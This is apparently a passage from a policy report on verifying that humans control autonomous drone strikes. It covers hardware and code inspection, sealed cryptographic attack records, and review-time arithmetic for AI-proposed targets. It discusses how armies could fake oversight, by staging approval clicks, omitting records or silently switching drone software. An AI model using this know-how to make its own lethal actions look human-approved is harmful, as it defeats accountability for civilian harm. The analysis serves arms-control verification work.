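None of these texts sets up a way for one state to check another. Under the December draft, each state was to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents, which leaves the investigation to the army's own government. The chairman's summary of the September report doesn't mention verification. In the UN transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents. This is weak evidence that the report contains them, because a machine transcribed the interpreter's English and no other speaker describes anything similar. The two-year mandate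 leaves room to add verification measures, though any party could veto them.

### A difference in software

Two crop drones could have the same camera, chip, radio and warhead, run the same model and mark the same vehicle. The first sends a picture to an operator and waits for her answer before it steers towards the vehicle, while the second skips that step. The difference between their programs may be a single condition, or a setting that an officer can change from a menu.

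Such drones look identical in a photograph, on a parade ground and in flight. Someone intercepting their radio traffic might notice that one of them exchanged messages before attacking, but encryption would hide the contents. Anews adds that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

An army can also convert its drones quickly. If a technician needs two minutes to load new software onto a drone, 50 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in under seven hours. An inspector's findings from one evening could therefore be wrong about every drone by the next morning, whereas a limit on uranium enrichment can give months of warning.

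### Hardware and code

Inspecting a drone's hardware can show whether a person controls its targeting, but only in extreme cases. If a drone has no receiver, nobody can approve its targets after launch. If it has no onboard processor that can recognise objects and no other sensor that could pick out a target, it probably cannot choose one on its own. Most modern military drones fall between these cases because they have both a radio and a capable chip, which are useful for navigation and much else.

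Designers could make the hardware more informative to inspectors by adding a lock that keeps the warhead unarmed until the drone receives a fresh code for that particular attack. Inspectors could then test whether the warhead stays unarmed without the code. This would show that something outside the drone had to approve the attack, but not that a person did, since a program at the ground station could issue codes automatically. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the ground station too, and would learn more about how the army fights.

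The step that waits for approval is ordinary software, separate from the model, and may be short enough for engineers to prove that it works as specified. Inspectors could therefore check that every path to the trigger passes through this step without examining the vehicle-recognition model. They would also have to compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the code they read is the code on the drone.

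Such an inspection would prove how one version of the software behaves on the drones examined, but it would not cover later updates. It could also reveal how the drone navigates, what it does when it loses its radio link and how an enemy might take control of it. Other arms producers would probably share Turkey's objection to disclosing source code.

### The CSET mechanisms

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an early study of how to verify limits on military AI. Mittelsteadt narrowed the problem to whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can control. For an autonomous weapon, the important function is the release of force.

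One of his mechanisms is the "verification zone", in which inspectors would examine only the parts of a weapon that deal directly with the AI and leave the rest covered. On the crop drone, these might be the chip that runs the model and its connections to the guidance system and the warhead. If no connection led from the chip to the trigger, inspectors could conclude, without seeing the radar or the radio, that the AI could not fire by itself. This applies managed access, as used in chemical inspections, to the inside of a machine. It works best for weapons that keep their functions on separate components, and poorly for a cheap drone that does everything on one chip.

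Mittelsteadt also considered how to keep the result valid after the inspectors leave. Anti-tamper techniques would reveal that someone had opened or replaced a component. Inspectors could also monitor the faint electromagnetic signals that working electronics give off, known as van Eck radiation, for changes since the inspection. A change could show that the equipment was running something new, but not necessarily what, so a harmless security patch might set off the same alarm as a forbidden update. An army would also have good reason to fear a sensor that records emissions from its weapons, because these can leak secrets.

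Later work supports the general approach more than the equipment. The survey by Baker and colleagues also relies partly on devices attached to chips, but many of these are still unbuilt or untested, and most are meant for data centres, which stay in one place and have a constant power supply. A small drone that may explode on its first mission is much less suited to carrying a tamper-proof device.

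### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep evidence of human control over each attack and examine it if someone later questions the attack. Each state would hold its own records, and cryptographic fingerprints would reveal any tampering.

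For one crop drone, the record might contain the pictures the operator saw, the software's recommendation, her commands and the time of each step. The army would send the record's fingerprint to a neutral body, perhaps within an hour. If a strike was later found to have hit a farm, investigators could ask for that one record and compare it with the fingerprint.

The fingerprints disclose very little, but their timing could be useful to an enemy. If the army sent one after each attack, anyone with access to the list could count the attacks. The army could instead send one fingerprint at the end of every hour, computed from all of that hour's records. Using a standard technique called a Merkle tree, it could later reveal one record and prove that the hourly fingerprint had covered it, without revealing the others.

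The larger problem is missing records. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without human approval. If all 1,000 are on file, investigators who pick 60 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. A cheating army would not file those 50, so no sample of the files would reveal them. Investigators therefore have to identify attacks from craters, wreckage, satellite pictures and witnesses, then ask for the record of each. A missing record would be suspicious, though a jammed link or a destroyed command post could also explain it. An agreement would have to set how many missing records count as normal.

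A false record is harder to detect. The army could seat a soldier at a screen and have him press a button that was connected to nothing. If the drone stored the approval code it received, investigators could check a recovered memory chip against the record. But the explosion would destroy many of the chips, and the enemy would recover most of the others and might tamper with them.

Sealed records are better than inspections for checking human control, because they cover the attack rather than the machine. Like the rules on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe suggest, they come too late to prevent anything. They also depend on states wanting attacks to be traceable, and governments removed the traceability requirement from the September report.

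| Method | What it could prove | What it would disclose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the hardware | That a drone cannot choose targets, or cannot wait for approval | Sensors, chips and radios | Most drones can do both |
| Reading the code | That this version waits for approval | Navigation, security flaws and responses to jamming | The next update |
| Verification zone | That the AI has no connection to the trigger | A few components | Cheap drones use one chip for everything |
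| Anti-tamper devices and emissions | That something has changed since the inspection | Possibly secrets in the signals | Harmless changes look suspicious |
| Sealed attack records | That a record existed soon after the attack and nobody has altered it | Very little, until investigators open it | Missing or staged records |

### A thousand targets in a day

Even a perfect record of an approval may not show human control. According to The Guardian's account in Antena 3, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war that began in February 2026, and the United States and Israel have used AI-based targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If a person makes the final choice, these are decision-support systems, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon would not cover.

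The number of minutes available for each target is

m = 60 × h × n / T

Here h is the hours worked per day, n is the number of review teams and T is the number of targets. The armed forces have not published the number of teams, so the staffing in the table is assumed. Each team is a post staffed in shifts 24 hours a day, handling one target at a time without breaks. The last column assumes that the software proposes three targets for every one that people approve, so the teams must examine 3,000 targets.

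| Review teams (assumed) | Minutes per target | Minutes if two of every three proposals are refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 72 | 24 |
| 100 | 144 | 48 |

With ten teams, a reviewer would have about 15 minutes to look at the pictures, check for a school or clinic nearby, estimate the civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage. That might be enough for a missile launcher in the desert, but it seems very short for an apartment building. If a proper review took two hours, the army would need 84 teams working around the clock, or about 250 crews on eight-hour shifts.

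These figures do not show that the approvals in Iran were a formality. An air force usually prepares much of its target list before a planned campaign starts. If ten teams had spent the previous 30 days on the same 1,000 targets, they would have had more than seven hours per target. The first day is therefore a weak test of human control. Reviewers are under more pressure later in a war, when crews look for mobile launchers and new targets appear by the hour. If software produced 1,000 proposals in an hour instead of a day, ten teams would have 36 seconds per target.

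Preparing targets early is risky because their use can change. A building that was a barracks when an analyst approved it may hold refugees a month later, so someone has to check it again shortly before the strike. An investigator would need to know when that last check took place, as well as the total time spent reviewing the target.

### Judgement or automatic assent

An approval log with a name and a time for each target would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack. But the log would look much the same whether the person had thought hard or pressed the button from habit, so investigators need records that would differ between the two cases.

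The obvious measure of human control is how long a reviewer spends on each target. A reviewer who approves 50 targets in a row at 20 seconds each is probably not judging them. But an army that expected an audit could tell its staff to wait five minutes before each approval. Variation in review time is more revealing than the average, since someone who is judging each target should take longer over a crowded street than over an empty airfield. The log should also record what material the reviewer opened, because a reviewer who looked only at the software's own summary had no independent reason to agree with it.

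Refusals are useful evidence too, but their number alone can mislead. Suppose one in ten of the software's proposals is wrong. A careful reviewer who refuses 80 per cent of the wrong proposals and mistakenly refuses 3 per cent of the right ones will refuse about 11 per cent in all. A careless reviewer could reach the same total by refusing proposals at random. A very low refusal rate is also ambiguous, because the software may be excellent or the reviewer may be inattentive.

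To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, investigators have to know which proposals were wrong. They may learn of some from damage reports and survivors, but slowly and incompletely. An army could learn faster by planting false targets among the real ones. Of 40 planted targets, the careful reviewer would catch about 32 and the careless one about four. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the scans. Doing this in wartime would be dangerous unless a reliable lock prevented attacks on planted targets, so it is safer to do it in exercises.

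Other records would show whether the organisation lets reviewers use their own judgement. Investigators could check how many targets each reviewer handled in a shift, whether she could ask for another photograph, and whether anyone overruled her when she refused to approve a target. If commanders regularly reversed refusals but never questioned approvals, reviewers would soon learn that they were expected to approve.

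Together, these records would reveal a good deal about an army's informants and intercepted calls, the speed of its decisions and the mistakes its software makes. No army would give them to a rival during a war, and few would do so afterwards. A military inspector general, a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read them, but a rival would still have to trust that body. The army could publish totals, such as the median review time and the share of planted targets its staff caught, and let an outside auditor check them against sealed records.

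Tests with planted targets may be the easiest part to show to foreign observers, who could watch the reviewers work with invented places and pictures without seeing any real intelligence. But reviewers who know that foreign officers are watching will probably take more care than they would at the end of a night shift weeks into a war.
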